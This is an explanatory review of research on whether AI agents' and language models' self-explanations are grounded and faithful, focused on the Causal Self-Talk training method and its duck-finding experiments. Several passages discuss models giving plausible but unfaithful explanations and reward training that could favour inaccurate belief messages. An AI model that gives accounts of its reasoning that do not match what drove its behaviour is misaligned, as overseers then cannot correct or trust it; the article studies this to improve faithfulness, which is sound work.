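# Faithfulness and Grounding of Self-Explanations by AI Agents and Language Models

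## What makes a self-explanation grounded or faithful?

A self-explanation is any statement an AI system makes about why it acted or answered as it did, or about the beliefs behind its behaviour. For example, a medical chatbot can list the symptoms behind a diagnosis, and a household robot can report where it expects to find a cup. A system that generates fluent text will produce such statements as readily as any others. Their value depends largely on whether they are grounded and faithful. A statement is grounded if an outsider can tell which state of the world it describes, and faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. A statement can have either property without the other, and one that has both can still be false.

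People use self-explanations to predict, correct and trust the systems that produce them. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) imagines a language model that diagnoses acid reflux. The user might ask what the diagnosis is based on, or tell the model to stop taking gender into account. Both requests assume that the model's explanation is connected to how it works. If the model based the diagnosis on a guess that the user had let slip, an explanation that lists symptoms gives the user nothing useful to correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

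### Agents, language models and their statements

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. For the robot, camera images come in and movement commands go out. It has only partial observation, because the camera shows one room at a time and the cup may be in another, so it needs some memory of what it saw earlier. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, use a standard notation for this arrangement. At each moment t the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory state mₜ, which it updates by a learned rule:

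mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ)

A second learned rule, πₜ = h(mₜ), turns the memory state mₜ into the policy πₜ, which gives the probability of each possible action. Both rules are neural networks, and training adjusts their numerical settings until the agent does well at its task. The memory state is a list of numbers, and learning to fetch cups does not require any one of them to correspond to the word "cup".

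A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes and feeds the results back to it. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. The model takes its own earlier text as input, so the chain of thought can affect the answer or action, but it may not.

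Suppose someone asks the robot for a cup and it drives to the kitchen. "The cup is in the kitchen" reports a belief and mentions no action. Before setting off, the robot might instead reason about what to do by writing "the cup was on the kitchen counter this morning, so I will look there". Or it might give a reason when questioned on its return, such as "I went to the kitchen because people keep cups there". *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls reasoning before the act explain-then-predict and giving a reason afterwards predict-then-explain. A reason given after the trip cannot have caused it, but we can still ask whether it describes the cause correctly. A belief report can come at any time, and it can influence the next action only if the designers feed it back into the system.

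### Plausible and faithful

The usual starting point for the vocabulary is Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. The paper describes a system with a separate component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. The training favours text that resembles a human explanation and never compares that text with how the system reached the decision.

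The robot's explanation could easily be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose training gave the robot a habit of turning left out of the hallway, and the kitchen happens to be on the left. Asked afterwards why it went there, the robot gives its explanation about where people keep cups. The reason is good and most listeners would accept it, but it played no part in the trip. If the kitchen were on the right, the robot would still turn left. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. Such an explanation may be the worst outcome here because it has legal consequences.

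Human ratings of explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with correct, human-written answers fails too, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision should describe the bad reasoning. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words would indicate a correct answer, even though every highlight would misrepresent which words mattered to the system.

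Faithfulness is also separate from truth. Suppose someone moves the cup to the bedroom while the robot is charging. The robot reports that the cup is in the kitchen, drives there and finds an empty counter. This report is false but faithful, because it states the estimate that sent the robot to the kitchen. If the robot had reported that the cup was in the bedroom and then driven to the kitchen, the report would have been true but unfaithful. The false report is more useful to an engineer because it points to an out-of-date memory rather than a steering fault.

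Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes and loses information, so a critic who looks for an input where the two differ will find one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, but, as they acknowledge, there is no standard account of what a network's "reasoning process" is or how to compare it with a sentence. In practice, researchers replace the general definition with something they can measure.

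### Two senses of "grounded"

Roy and colleagues call an explanation grounded when it uses a representation whose meaning outsiders already know. They contrast this with using the agent's own memory state as the explanation of its behaviour. That explanation is completely faithful, because the memory state directly determines the action, but it is useless to almost everyone. For example, a certain pattern of numbers might reliably send a robot to the kitchen, but its owner could not tell from the numbers that it was going there for a cup.

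*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies a version of this problem with more than one agent. In one of its games, two simulated cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding, and they learn to coordinate by exchanging lists of numbers. An observer cannot tell whether a message gives the car's exact coordinates or only announces that it is entering the intersection. No dictionary exists for such a code, so the paper proposes treating two messages as equivalent when either one would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. Formally, the meaning of a message z, for a listener who observes x_b, is the probability distribution p(x_a | z, x_b) over the situations x_a that the speaker might be in. By this standard, the content of "the cup is in the kitchen" is the set of probabilities that a competent listener would assign to the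 cup's possible locations on hearing it.

Andreas and colleagues explain why they did not define a message by the action it triggers. Suppose a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a hidden shape. The shape is a large hexagon, but the listener's language only has words for shapes with "few" or "many" sides. Sometimes only "few" will make the listener pull the right lever. Judged by the listener's action, "few" is then the best translation of "hexagon", even though it gives the listener a false belief about the shape. So a code that produces the right behaviour may still be a poor guide to what the system represents.

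In work on the written reasoning of robots and cars, "grounded" generally means "supported by observation", while in work on belief reports and internal codes it generally means "intelligible as a claim about the world". In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path, and they count that reasoning as grounded when the observed scene supports it. If a robot reports that the cup is in the kitchen, but has never seen the kitchen and has no other evidence about it, the report is grounded as Roy and colleagues use the word, because everyone understands it. Foutter and colleagues would call it ungrounded, because nothing the robot has observed supports it.

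### Correlational and causal faithfulness

Roy and colleagues replace the general idea of faithfulness with two measurable quantities. Let z be the statement that the agent produces.

- Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour is consistent with z when it reports z.
- Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour would become consistent with a new value z′, and no longer with z, if someone changed the statement from z to z′.

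An observer can measure the correlational kind by letting the robot run and noting how often "the cup is in the kitchen" precedes a trip to the kitchen. Measuring the causal kind requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system or its input to see what follows. In this case, the observer replaces "kitchen" with "bedroom" and watches where the robot goes.

A self-explanation can be true and match an agent's behaviour without describing what caused it. Suppose that the robot's memory correctly records where its camera last saw the cup, and that a separate output turns this record into a sentence. The policy doesn't use the record and sends the robot around the house in a fixed order, starting with the kitchen. While the cup stays in the kitchen, the statement is true and agrees with the behaviour every time, but neither the statement nor the record plays any part in producing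 that behaviour.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had pairs of trained agents play simple games, in which a table of payoffs rewards each combination of moves, and let them send each other messages without reducing their payoffs. In some of these games, an agent's messages carried information about its own next move, so an observer would naturally conclude that the agents were communicating, but the messages had no effect on the other agent or on the game. Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when a message depends statistically on what the sender sees or does, and positive listening when the message changes the receiver's behaviour. Most measures then in use captured only signalling, which can arise as a by-product of the task and the network's design. To detect listening, they substituted each possible message in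 turn and calculated how strongly the receiver's action depended on it. The same logic applies when designers feed a self-explanation back into the agent, because the agent is then both sender and receiver.

Causal faithfulness is the stronger property, but even a score of zero does not by itself show that a statement misdescribes the process. Many belief reports are plain read-outs, which take information from the memory state but don't feed into anything else. Roy and colleagues note that such a read-out cannot be causally faithful, whatever it reports. Similarly, moving the needle of a car's fuel gauge to "full" puts no petrol in the tank, yet the gauge may accurately report the quantity that determines how far the car will go. Causal faithfulness adds a check that anyone with access to the statement can run at any time, including in unfamiliar conditions where past agreement is a weak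 guide. Roy and colleagues designed a training method, Causal Self-Talk, to give agents this property.

A high score can also mislead. A robot that drives to the bedroom after someone inserts "the cup is in the bedroom" might be treating the sentence as an order, but relying on something else when nobody interferes. Both kinds of evidence together are much more convincing than either alone.

The term "causal faithfulness" also varies between authors. Siegel and colleagues use it for the requirement that a model's answer depend on the reasoning text before it, and use "explanatory" faithfulness when asking only whether an explanation reflects the decision process. Their causal requirement is weaker than Roy and colleagues' in one respect, because an answer can depend on the reasoning text without matching it, as it would if every edit to the text changed the answer at random. Li requires dependence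 in both directions: changing a model's statements should change its behaviour, and training that changes the behaviour should change the statements. The second requirement can apply to reasons given after the behaviour, which tests of the first cannot assess.

### Behavioural and mechanistic tests

A behavioural test looks only at a system's inputs and outputs, while a mechanistic test examines its internals. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that mechanistic work must both engage with the model's internals and support its causal claims by intervening on them.

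One behavioural test is to move the cup to another room in full view of the robot and check whether its report and its route change together. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build on this approach to define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Across 18 language models, they found that explanations did help, although between 5 and 15 per cent of them misled all five predictors.

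Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of inputs and outputs measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because different internal processes could produce the answer and the explanation. Agreement across many well-chosen situations is still useful for predicting where the robot will go next, but much less so for ruling out a hidden process or guaranteeing behavior in untested situations.

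Foutter and colleagues draw a similar but slightly different distinction, between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. One can judge behavioural faithfulness from reasoning and actions as they occur, by checking that the description of the scene, the justification and the manoeuvre agree. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the effect of overwriting a reasoning step carry through to the action, and that the original decision have no other route to the action. They prove that a mechanistically faithful system would pass every consistency check if the checker never erred. The converse is false, because a system can write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its action by a path that bypasses that reasoning.

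The most common tool for looking inside a model is the probe, or decoder. It is a small model that researchers train to predict a specific piece of information from another model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. For the robot, they would collect many memory states along with the cup's location in each case, and fit a simple formula that predicts the location from the memory state. If the formula gives the right room for new memory states, the memory contains that information, but the policy may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

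Even a successful probe may not show that information about the cup is present, because a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting unrelated patterns. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is large when the success comes from the representation and small when it may come from the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels. If a probe fails, the information may be absent or encoded in a form too complicated for that probe to read.

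To get from presence to use, researchers intervene on what the probe has found. Amnesic probing removes it. If the probe reads a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the cup is in the kitchen, along a direction w in the memory state m, the edited state is

m′ = m − (m·w / ‖w‖²) w

which is the old state with everything along that direction taken out. If the robot can no longer find its way to the cup, the information mattered, provided that the edit damaged nothing else. If it carries on as before, the memory may simply hold a second copy elsewhere. Activation patching makes a swap instead. Researchers take the relevant component from a run in which the cup was in the bedroom and insert it into a run in which the cup is in the kitchen. A robot that now heads for the bedroom is using that component. This works even when the spoken report is a mere read-out, because the intervention acts on the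 information behind the report and leaves the sentence alone.

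## Can an agent be trained so that its stated beliefs drive its actions?

Roy and colleagues developed a training method called Causal Self-Talk, which gives an agent its own belief reports as input and repeatedly erases its memory during training so that it needs them. They tested the method at DeepMind on agents that search for ducks in a simulated five-room house. When an experimenter replaced a report with one naming a random room, these agents went to that room much more often than agents trained without the method. But the replacement only works if the experimenter also erases the agent's memory, so it is less clear whether the reports affect what the agent does when nobody interferes.

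### Five requirements

Roy and colleagues say that most developers of neural networks never use explanation methods, because the methods reduce performance, do not scale, or give explanations that nobody can trust. They list five requirements for such methods and argue that existing ones tend to fail at least one.

- **Grounded:** outsiders know what the explanation means, which may take extra training data to achieve.
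- **Flexible:** the method can produce explanations in many forms, such as categories, graphs or sentences, and ideally works with any kind of input, output and architecture.
- **Minimally interfering:** the method has little effect on how the system trains and runs.
- **Scalable:** once the method works, applying it to a network of any size is straightforward.
- **Faithful:** the explanation is accurate, and ideally takes the form of a causal model that people can check by intervention.

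Older approaches meet some of these requirements at the expense of others.

| Approach | Meets | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the network's internal state as its own explanation | Minimal interference, scalability, faithfulness | Grounding, flexibility |
| Attribution: estimate how much each input feature or training example contributed | Minimal interference, usually scalability | Flexibility, and in some cases faithfulness |
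| Structured networks: force intermediate steps into a readable form | Grounding, faithfulness | Minimal interference, and much flexibility and scalability |
| Reverse-engineer the network by hand | Minimal interference, at best faithfulness | Scalability, grounding, flexibility |
| Decoders: train a small model to read information out of the network | Grounding, flexibility, scalability, minimal interference | Faithfulness |

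Structured networks already let a stated belief drive a decision. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts concepts that people have chosen and then computes its answer from them, so anyone can edit a predicted concept and see the effect on the answer. But the designer has to know the right concepts in advance, and the representation that works best for a task is often not the easiest for people to read.

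A decoder avoids this drawback because it does not change the network, but the agent may not use the information that the decoder reads out. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that language model agents often represent relevant information more reliably than they act on it.

Roy and colleagues argue that an agent's internal state is neither grounded nor flexible, so a readable explanation needs a separate model of the agent. This model has to be learned, because building it by hand would not scale. If people are to check the model by intervening on it, changes in the model must produce matching changes in the agent, and this mapping has to be learned too. Their design does this in the most direct way, by giving the model's output back to the agent as an input.

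### From a decoder to self-talk

The design starts with an ordinary decoder. At each moment it turns the memory state mₜ into a probability distribution over possible messages, and then draws one message at random from that distribution:

q(zₜ) = g(mₜ),  zₜ ~ q(zₜ)

For the robot that fetches cups, q might give "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1. Training adjusts g until the messages agree with labels that people understand.

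No later step uses zₜ, so the obvious fix is to wire the message back in. In a re-routed decoder, the agent's next memory state depends on the message as well as on the new observation and the old memory:

mₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₜ)

The square brackets mean that the observation and the message are joined into one input. A path now runs from the message to the action, but training has little reason to make use of it. The decoder computed zₜ from mₜ, and the update rule f receives mₜ anyway. If y is the location of the cup, then

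P(y | mₜ, zₜ) = P(y | mₜ)

Once the memory is known, the message adds no information about where the cup is. Relying on it can also lead to worse choices, because the message is drawn at random. In the example, one message in ten would be "bedroom" although the memory favours the kitchen, so a robot that relied on the message would sometimes take the wrong route.

Roy and colleagues describe the problem as one of communication. The sender and the receiver of the message are the same memory state, so the message can never be news. Their remedy is to make the two differ. They keep the current message but replace the current memory with the agent's own memory from an earlier moment s:

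m̃ₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₛ),  where s < t

The tilde marks a counterfactual state, which gives the policy π̃ₜ₊₁ = h(m̃ₜ₊₁). Suppose the robot saw the cup in the kitchen at breakfast and in the bedroom at noon. Training restores the robot's breakfast memory and gives it the noon message, "the cup is in the bedroom". The message is the robot's only record that the cup moved, so the robot will waste a trip to the kitchen unless it has learned to use the message.

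### Three versions of the training

Swapping the memory makes the message useful, but training also needs a definition of success after a swap. Roy and colleagues tried three.

The version called CST-RL replaces the agent's memory with an older one while the agent is acting in its environment, then lets it continue. It trains the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The training objective needs no new term, because an agent that uses its messages well collects more reward after a swap. If the older memory always comes from the start of the episode, the procedure amounts to applying dropout, a standard technique that randomly blanks parts of a network during training, to the whole memory at once. The drawback is that the agent needs additional experience in the environment.

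CST-MR, for memory reconstruction, asks the message to restore the memory that the swap removed. It penalises the squared distance between the counterfactual memory and the real one:

L_MR = ‖m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖²

CST-PD, for policy distillation, asks only that the message restore the agent's behaviour:

L_PD = Σⱼ γ(j) · D_KL(πₜ₊ⱼ ‖ π̃ₜ₊ⱼ),  for j = 1, 2, 3, …

D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. γ(j) sets the weight of a mismatch j steps later. So the loss is small when an agent with an old memory and a current message would act as the real agent does.

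Training with these two losses can simulate the memory swaps on recorded episodes, so the agent doesn't have to act on a swapped memory. Every pair of moments in an episode can supply a training example, so an episode of 5,000 steps could in principle yield about 12.5 million examples. Policy distillation also has the aim closest to faithfulness, because it trains the message to account for what the agent was going to do, whereas reward training favours any message that helps.

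### The DaxDucks task

Roy and colleagues wanted a task that was easy to learn but impossible to do well without keeping track of something out of sight. Their task, DaxDucks, takes place in a simulated house with a middle room and four outer rooms, with walls of different colours. Four identical ducks stand in the outer rooms, and each has one of the invented tags "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork". The agent sees the house from a first-person view and also receives text. Each trial begins in the middle room, with the agent facing a random direction and given an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." To read a duck's tag, the agent has to enter its room and look straight at it, which displays a line such as "This is a kleeg." Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward.

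At the start of each new trial, the environment shuffles the tags with probability 0.1. An agent that remembers which duck is which can therefore go directly to the right room for about ten trials on average, until a shuffle makes its beliefs outdated. Well-trained agents earned a total reward of about 200 per 5,000-step episode. Each correct duck is worth one point, so they reached one about every 25 steps.

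The agents were conventional, with a 512-unit recurrent network for memory. Training took 12 to 48 hours with 4,096 copies running in parallel.

The messages took two forms. The one-hot form had four parts, one for each tag, and each part marked one room as that tag's location. The language form was a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." In both cases, training compared the message with a ground-truth label.

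All three versions used the simplest kind of swap, which always restored m₀, the agent's memory from the start of the episode. The agent has seen nothing at that point, so the swap effectively wipes its memory. In CST-RL, a wipe occurred with probability 0.03 at each step, or about once every 33 steps. Wipes were thus almost as frequent as new trials, so to benefit from a tag it had read, an agent would often need its messages to carry the information across several wipes before the next shuffle. CST-MR simulated a wipe at every step of the recorded episodes. CST-PD divided the recorded episodes into blocks of random length, with probability 0.03 of a new block at each step, and compared the two policies until the end of the block, weighting every step equally.

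To measure correlational faithfulness, Roy and colleagues looked at every moment when an undisturbed agent was in the middle room. They recorded the probability its message distribution gave to the tag it was looking for being in the room it visited next, whether or not the duck was really there. When the messages were sentences, they calculated how likely the agent was to produce each of the four possible room sentences and scaled the results to add up to one.

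To measure causal faithfulness, they inserted a message at the start of each trial that named a random outer room as the location of the instructed tag, and recorded how often the agent visited that room next. An agent that ignored the message would do so about one time in four. The message was false about three times in four, so an agent that followed it would usually miss a reward.

### Results

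With one-hot messages, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk had substantially higher causal faithfulness than either decoder, and about the same correlational faithfulness. The ordinary decoder could not score above chance on causal faithfulness because its messages don't feed back into the agent. The re-routed decoder scored only slightly above chance, an effect Roy and colleagues call "relatively tiny". These results are averages over five to ten training runs for each method.

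The contrast with the re-routed decoder is the most informative part of the experiment, because the wiring is the same and only the training differs. An agent with a re-routed decoder has an empty memory only at the start of an episode, when its message is a guess. It never learns to read its messages, because they are worthless when its memory is empty and unnecessary when its memory is full.

All agents earned similarly high rewards in the task, which is good evidence that the method interferes little with performance. The evidence that it scales is weaker. Roy and colleagues argue that it does because the training procedure is simple, but they tested it on only one small agent in one task.

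Language messages gave weaker results than one-hot messages. CST-RL again produced the largest gain in causal faithfulness and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR failed. Depending on the run, it either disrupted the agent's learning of the task or left the messages without influence. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences did worse because they cover one tag while one-hot messages cover all four. A one-hot message identifies which of the 24 possible arrangements of four tags in four rooms is correct, while a sentence about the gavagai leaves six possibilities. If a wipe occurs after such a sentence and the next instruction is to find a kleeg, the agent has to search again.

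This may also explain why memory reconstruction did worst. The memory holds everything the agent has retained, including the positions of the other three tags, and a sentence about one duck could not restore all of it. The squared distance in L_MR weights every unit equally, so the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to simplify the memory, which would make the agent worse at the task.

### Steering the agent with messages

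If injected messages guide the agent, true ones should make it better at finding ducks. To test this, Roy and colleagues first measured the agent in two reference conditions. In the harder one, the environment shuffled the tags before every trial, so remembering earlier trials didn't help. In the easier one, the tags were never shuffled, so the agent could learn their arrangement once and use it for the rest of the episode. They then repeated the harder condition, but began each trial by inserting a message with the correct location of every tag or, for sentences, of the instructed tag.

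Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk used this information to gain reward, and those trained with CST-RL did so most effectively. A person could therefore direct the agent by editing a statement about the world, without knowing how the agent's memory works.

The steering test also helps address the concern that an agent may be treating an inserted statement as an order. The test's one-hot messages are harder to interpret as orders because they list all four tags, and the agent has to combine the list with its instruction to work out where to go. That is closer to how a belief works, since the same belief should lead to different actions when the goal changes. A more demanding test would insert a complete list once and check whether the agent still used it several instructions later.

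### Do the messages matter when the memory is intact?

Every demonstration that the messages control the agent was made just after the agent's memory had been wiped. These demonstrations do not show that the messages also control the agent when its memory is intact.

In ordinary operation, an agent trained with Causal Self-Talk is in the same position as one with a re-routed decoder. Its memory is full, and its message repeats part of the memory's contents. The update rule could have learned to use the message when the memory is blank and to rely on the memory otherwise. A blank memory is easy to recognise because it is always the same state, m₀, and none of the three training objectives discourages this switching. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they have to revert the memory to m₀ to intervene effectively on the message, which suggests that the agent tends to rely on an intact memory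 when the two disagree.

The experiments show that the message contains enough information to send the agent to a particular room, and that the agent responds in line with the message's ordinary meaning. When nobody intervenes, the same messages match where the agent goes next about as well as a decoder's do, so they are very likely related to the information that guides the agent. But the messages could be an accurate copy of that information and have no effect on where the agent goes without intervention, if its memory alone determines that.

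A direct test would change the message alone, the memory alone, and both together. Changing both matters because when either can substitute for the other, changing only one may have no visible effect. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) studied this problem in an artificial network with known redundant pairs of components, where disabling one component could not reveal its relation to the other. Interventions on pairs were much more informative. As the number of pair interventions rose from 4 to 56, the average error in predicting the effects of untried interventions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In DaxDucks, the memory and the message are such a pair. If changing the message alone had no effect, this would show that the agent doesn't need the message, but not that it never uses it.

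### An existing belief or a new channel?

Causal Self-Talk's special training clearly makes agents respond to their messages, since agents with re-routed decoders hardly respond without it. Roy and colleagues compare their simulated swaps to interchange intervention training, in which, as Tomaszewski explains, researchers supply a causal structure and train a network to implement it. Finding that structure afterwards confirms that the training worked, but it is little evidence of how the network would have operated without that training.

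The ordinary decoder matched Causal Self-Talk on correlational faithfulness, so an agent's memory can contain an estimate of where the tags are, and the agent can act in agreement with it, without any self-talk. This suggests that Causal Self-Talk allows words to change an estimate the agent would form anyway.

However, even an ordinary decoder, whose messages have no effect while the agent is running, can change the agent during training, which may alter the agent's memory so that the right messages become easier to produce. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) used this effect deliberately in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They trained agents to find the odd one out among several objects and, as a side task, to predict explanations that the environment supplied. The agents never received their own explanations as inputs. In one experiment, the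 correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Agents trained without explanations relied mainly on colour. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time in a later test where each feature pointed to a different object.

An explanation such as "it is correct because of its shape" thus came to describe the agent well partly because the agent had learned to produce it. Something similar could happen with beliefs about ducks. Designers can prevent this by blocking the decoder's training signal from reaching the rest of the network. Roy and colleagues note that they could similarly limit the effects of self-talk, or add self-talk to an agent that already works. Comparing that agent before and after would show how much self-talk had changed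 it.

Training that builds a new channel from a robot's stated beliefs to its actions is exactly what someone needs if they want to correct the robot's beliefs by typing a sentence. But if they want to know why an existing robot went to the kitchen last week, an explanation from a retrained version may describe a different system.

### Limits and later work

Roy and colleagues attribute the main weaknesses of their experiments to always returning to the start of the episode. This forces them to wipe the agent's memory before each intervention, and it means the message must contain everything that matters for the agent's behaviour. A list of four tags can do that in DaxDucks, but no short message could in a more complex environment. They propose using the general form of the method, in which training restores memories from many earlier moments. The message then only needs to convey what has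 changed, and the agent has to learn to combine it with what it still remembers.

This might also answer the question about ordinary operation. A blank memory is easy to recognise, but an old memory looks much like a current one. An agent that could not tell them apart would do best to trust the message whenever it disagreed with the memory, including when someone had edited the message and left the memory intact. Roy and colleagues did not test this.

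They also warn that reward training may have done well because, in DaxDucks, an accurate message is usually the most profitable one. In other tasks, a less accurate message might earn more. For example, if the agent thinks the gavagai is probably in the red room but could check the blue room much more quickly, a message that sent it to the blue room first might earn more than one that gave its best estimate. Policy distillation is less exposed to this problem, but it has to identify which features of behaviour are important, and Roy and colleagues think that better imitation methods would help. Memory reconstruction may be unworkable when the memory is very large or changes in length. It is also unclear how well any version works with few labels, or in situations where the messages had no supervision. Beliefs are only part of an answer to "Why did you do that?", which might also mention goals,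 plans and how the agent expects the world to respond.

There appears to be no direct follow-up in a richer environment. The closest work is on language-model agents that keep a written account of their beliefs, and it involves the same choice about how to connect beliefs to actions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the standard system chooses its actions with access to both its stated belief and its full history, much like a re-routed decoder. A variant discards the older history at every step and keeps only the starting context and the latest belief, action and observation, which resembles a permanent memory wipe. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) jointly trains the belief updates and actions of an agent that carries a belief from step to step in simulated household tasks.

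When the written belief replaces the history, the agent's past can influence its next action only through the text. This rules out reliance on a second copy in memory, but leaving something out of the text can hurt performance. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with existing language models, without further training, on guessing games and on solving customers' problems. Compared with the same models given their full history, success rates fell by up to 58 per cent for the worst-affected model and up to 17 per cent for the least affected. The reason was often visible in the written beliefs. In a code-breaking game, for instance, a model wrongly concluded that no digit could appear twice, and the error persisted into later turns.

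Training can reduce or even reverse this loss. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write beliefs with a level of certainty attached, and another to act on the goal, those beliefs and the current observation. In text adventure games, the pair succeeded in 72.8 per cent of tasks with a smaller base model and 79.3 per cent with a larger one, compared with 58.3 and 74.0 per cent for agents trained to act directly. So requiring a message to contain everything relevant is less restrictive when the message can be a page of text. This design still guarantees only that actions depend on the text, not that they match it. Testing for a match would require editing a belief and observing what the agent does.

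## Why is it hard to label what an agent believes?

To train an agent to report its beliefs, designers need examples of correct reports. A simulator stores the location of every object, but not where the agent expects to find it. In DaxDucks, the duck-finding task, Roy and colleagues used the tags' true locations as labels and treated the resulting messages as the agent's beliefs. Using true locations is reasonable in a small simulated house, where a competent agent is wrong mainly about things it has not seen. Using the truth as a label is harder to justify when the agent may represent the world in ways its designers do not understand, and it cannot be done when nobody knows the truth.

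### What a decoder learns from true locations

Suppose that the agent saw the kleeg in the blue room and a new trial has just begun. The environment has shuffled the tags with probability 0.1. If a shuffle makes every arrangement equally likely, it leaves the kleeg in the blue room a quarter of the time. The probability that the kleeg is still there is therefore

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925

and each of the other three rooms has probability 0.025. None of the labels contains these numbers. In 37 of every 40 such trials, on average, the label is "blue", and in the other three it names a room that the agent has no particular reason to suspect.

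A decoder can still learn the probabilities, because of the way training scores it. Under log loss, the penalty for each example is −log q(y | m), where q(y | m) is the probability that the decoder gave to the true state y after reading the memory m. The average penalty splits into two parts:

E[−log q(y | m)] = H(y | m) + E[D_KL(p(y | m) ‖ q(y | m))]

H(y | m) is the uncertainty about the world that remains after reading the memory, and no decoder can reduce it. The other part is zero only when q(y | m) equals p(y | m), which is how often each state actually occurs when the agent has that memory. In the example, a decoder that gives the blue room 0.925 has an average penalty of 0.35. A decoder that gives it 0.99 and divides the rest equally averages 0.44, because the rare shuffles add large penalties.

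So the best possible decoder reports what an ideal reader, with unlimited experience of the environment, would infer from the agent's memory, but the agent's policy may use something else. For example, it might send the agent to the last room where it saw the tag, as if tags never moved. In DaxDucks this agent would behave just like one that gave the blue room a probability of 0.925, since both would try that room first. We could tell them apart by offering a choice between 0.95 of a point for certain and a full point if the first room the agent enters contains the kleeg. An agent that used the correct probability would take the certain reward, while one that ignored shuffles would take the bet because it would treat the blue room as certain to contain the kleeg.

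The label therefore has several candidates. The table shows their values for a trial in which a shuffle moved the kleeg to the green room without the agent seeing it.

| Candidate label | Where is the kleeg? |
|---|---|
| True state of the world | Green, with certainty |
| Best inference from everything the agent has observed | Blue 0.925, other rooms 0.025 each |
| Best inference from the agent's memory, if it has kept nothing about the tags | 0.25 for each room |
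| Estimate behind a policy that assumes tags never move | Blue, with certainty |

The best inference about where the kleeg is can also change while its true location and the simulator's label stay the same. Suppose the agent remembers where the gavagai was and looks there before searching for the kleeg. If the gavagai is still there, a shuffle is unlikely, and the probability that the kleeg is in the blue room rises to about 0.98. If the agent finds the dax there instead, a shuffle must have occurred, and the probability falls to one in three.

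### Belief reports in simulated worlds

Training on true labels can produce false reports, and in some circumstances it should. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained agents to reach a "subgoal" square in a grid before collecting a preferred object. In the main version, an agent saw only the five-by-five window of squares around itself. Whenever it reached the subgoal, the four objects in the grid swapped places with probability 0.1. Alongside their policy, the agents learned an extra output that gave the probability that each object was in each square.

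The reported locations changed only when the swap happened in view, so they were false after an unseen swap. The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. In one test, the researchers moved an agent away from its preferred object to the subgoal and then swapped the objects. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location if it could see the swap, but its choice did not change if it could not.

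The training labels always gave an object's true location, but after an unseen swap the agent's memory held no information about the new location, so the best available answer was the old one. This is good evidence that the reports followed what the agent could have learned, and not just the state of the world. It is weaker evidence about what drove the agent's behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the reports do not cause the policy's choices, because both are read out from the same memory. The policy could have relied on a different part of that memory.

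Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted these reports as labels for training a second network to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Without belief labels, that network had already learned to predict how agents would act after unseen swaps. But it could not output what an agent believed, and beliefs with no immediate effect on behaviour were hard to recover. The researchers doubted that their solution would scale, partly because it requires access to other agents' beliefs.

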